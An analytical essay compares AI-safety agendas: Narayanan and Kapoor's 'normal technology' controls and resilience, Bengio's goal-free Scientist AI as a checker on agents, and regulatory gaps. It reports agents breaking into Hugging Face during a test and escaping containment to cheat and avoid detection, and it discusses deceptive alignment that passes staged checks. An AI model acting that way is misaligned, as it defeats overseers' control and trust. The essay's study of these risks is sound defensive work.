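Narayanan and Kapoor want to treat all AI much as governments treat cars, electricity or the internet. They think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, and would rather discuss power, the ability to change one's environment. The standard worry is that greater capability will give AI systems more power, and that people will then lose control of them. Alignment researchers try to ensure that a powerful system has good aims, while Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent capable systems from getting so much power.

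Sceptics of AGI would rely largely on existing safety methods. Auditors can test a system before and during use, and circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a safety limit. Under the principle of least privilege, a program can reach only the data and tools its task requires. Designers can also make a system's actions reversible.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misuse. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employees might ask a model to collect public information and then write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. Giving it enough personal data to do so would create a new security risk. They therefore rely mainly on email filters, secure browsers and staff training. A filter that blocks a fraudulent email works the same way whether a person, a narrow program or an AGI wrote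 it.

They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the risk is zero and more research could tell us. They expect misaligned systems to fail early, because organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly, its owner would shut it down long before considering it for more important work.

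Events since then have weakened this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected the risks to come mainly from deployment, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test, and nobody had yet trusted them with an important job. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent cases in which agents escaped containment to cheat at their tasks and tried to avoid detection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the developers failed to isolate the agents, and that isolation is an ordinary engineering problem. But engineers don't usually have to contain software that searches for ways out.

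Their approach also assumes that people with AI tools can keep up with AI systems. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In experiments on oversight, however, people's answers often added little to a model's. But those experiments used fixed questions, and a company can control an AI system in many ways besides answering questions better than it does.

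Demand for general-purpose agents is a more direct problem. An assistant that manages someone's health, money and travel needs access to all three, so least privilege offers much less protection. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that letting AI complete larger tasks by itself will be "an ever-present temptation". They reply that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable, and that regulation should step in where this incentive is too weak. The incentive should work for mistakes that hurt the customer, but a company has less reason to prevent harm to other people.

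### Resilience

If models will sometimes cause harm whatever their developers do, society can prepare to withstand it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful AI. They defend resilience most recently in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). Nuclear nonproliferation works to some extent because weapons require enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

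Kapoor and Narayanan give an example from computer security. For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and anyone could download them. The tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, they propose screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI.

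Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait the years that companies take to adopt new technology. They also concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that governments have invested too little in protecting them. Suppose 95% of a country's 2,000 hospitals fix a flaw before criminals get a model that can exploit it. The other 100 are still exposed, and an AI agent can try every one. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to models might help in the short run. A delay of a few months is most valuable if hospitals use it to fix their software.

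People who reject the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook can still support many of their policy proposals. *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI could be unlike earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. It adds that their policy conclusions may be correct for the opposite reason, because defenders must keep up if AI is abnormal. The agreement is limited because Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition and open models, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

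### Broad knowledge without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals, meaning preferences for some outcomes over others. Removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. A narrow system limits intelligence, while their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep broad knowledge but have no goals, and could only answer questions with probabilities. Researchers call earlier versions of this idea tool AI or an oracle.

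| | No goals | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow knowledge** | A program that looks for tumours in scans | A chess program, which prefers winning to losing |
| **Broad knowledge** | Scientist AI | A general-purpose agent |

An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing, and may pick up human drives along the way. Scientist AI would treat writing as evidence. Its training data would record that somebody claimed something, and the system would estimate whether the claim was true. It would consider many theories that could explain the data and average their predictions:

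$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_i P(\text{theory}_i \mid \text{data}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory}_i)$$

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but a proposed action has a 20% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. Scientist AI would estimate the risk at 10%, whereas a system that used only one theory might estimate it at zero.

Its training would also never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. A forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail by prompting customers to withdraw their money. If developers rewarded a system whenever such forecasts came true, it could learn to make them come true. Training on a fixed set of past data removes that incentive.

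*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do that, and nothing in the training favours them. If a disaster required ten such errors, each with an independent 10% chance, its probability would be one in ten billion.

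However, a single gap in the data could cause all ten errors at once. The proof doesn't cover this because it compares the predictor with the best prediction the data support, which may itself be wrong. It also excludes misuse and leaves open exactly how to turn ordinary text into records of who claimed what. LawZero (2026), the organisation where Bengio is developing the idea, nevertheless announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany.

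Scientist AI doesn't give buyers the agents they want, so its designers also offer it as a check on agents. If an agent proposed installing a software update, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the update when the risk was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining these predictions with independent verification and controls on the whole system. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say the checker must be at least as capable as the agent, so it needs to be competent wherever the agent is. Unlike an email filter, the checker therefore needs broad competence within one system, but that competence doesn't have to come from a single underlying ability.

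They also admit that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out its answer. They therefore think technical measures need the support of laws and treaties.

### Dangers without a regulator

The critics' programmes address many harms that agendas built for AGI mostly overlook, such as invented medical notes and failures to warn of sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor add discrimination, job losses and the concentration of power. These problems would matter even if AI never improved again, and researchers can already measure some of them.

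But sector-by-sector protection is weak where nobody is responsible. An assistant that changes a patient's medicine to save money might satisfy both the medical and the financial regulator if each looks only at its own part. AI companies' use of their own models for research is a bigger gap, because it has no outside customer and often no specialised regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to be automated gradually, so they see less need to watch for a sudden acceleration. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

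Deceptive alignment is a problem for staged testing in any sector. A system that behaved well only while a physician was checking every case would pass Utah's first stage. Random checks could catch it if it couldn't tell which cases the physician would see. If it misbehaved in 1% of cases, a random sample of 100 would include at least one bad case 63% of the time, though the physician would still have to recognise the problem.
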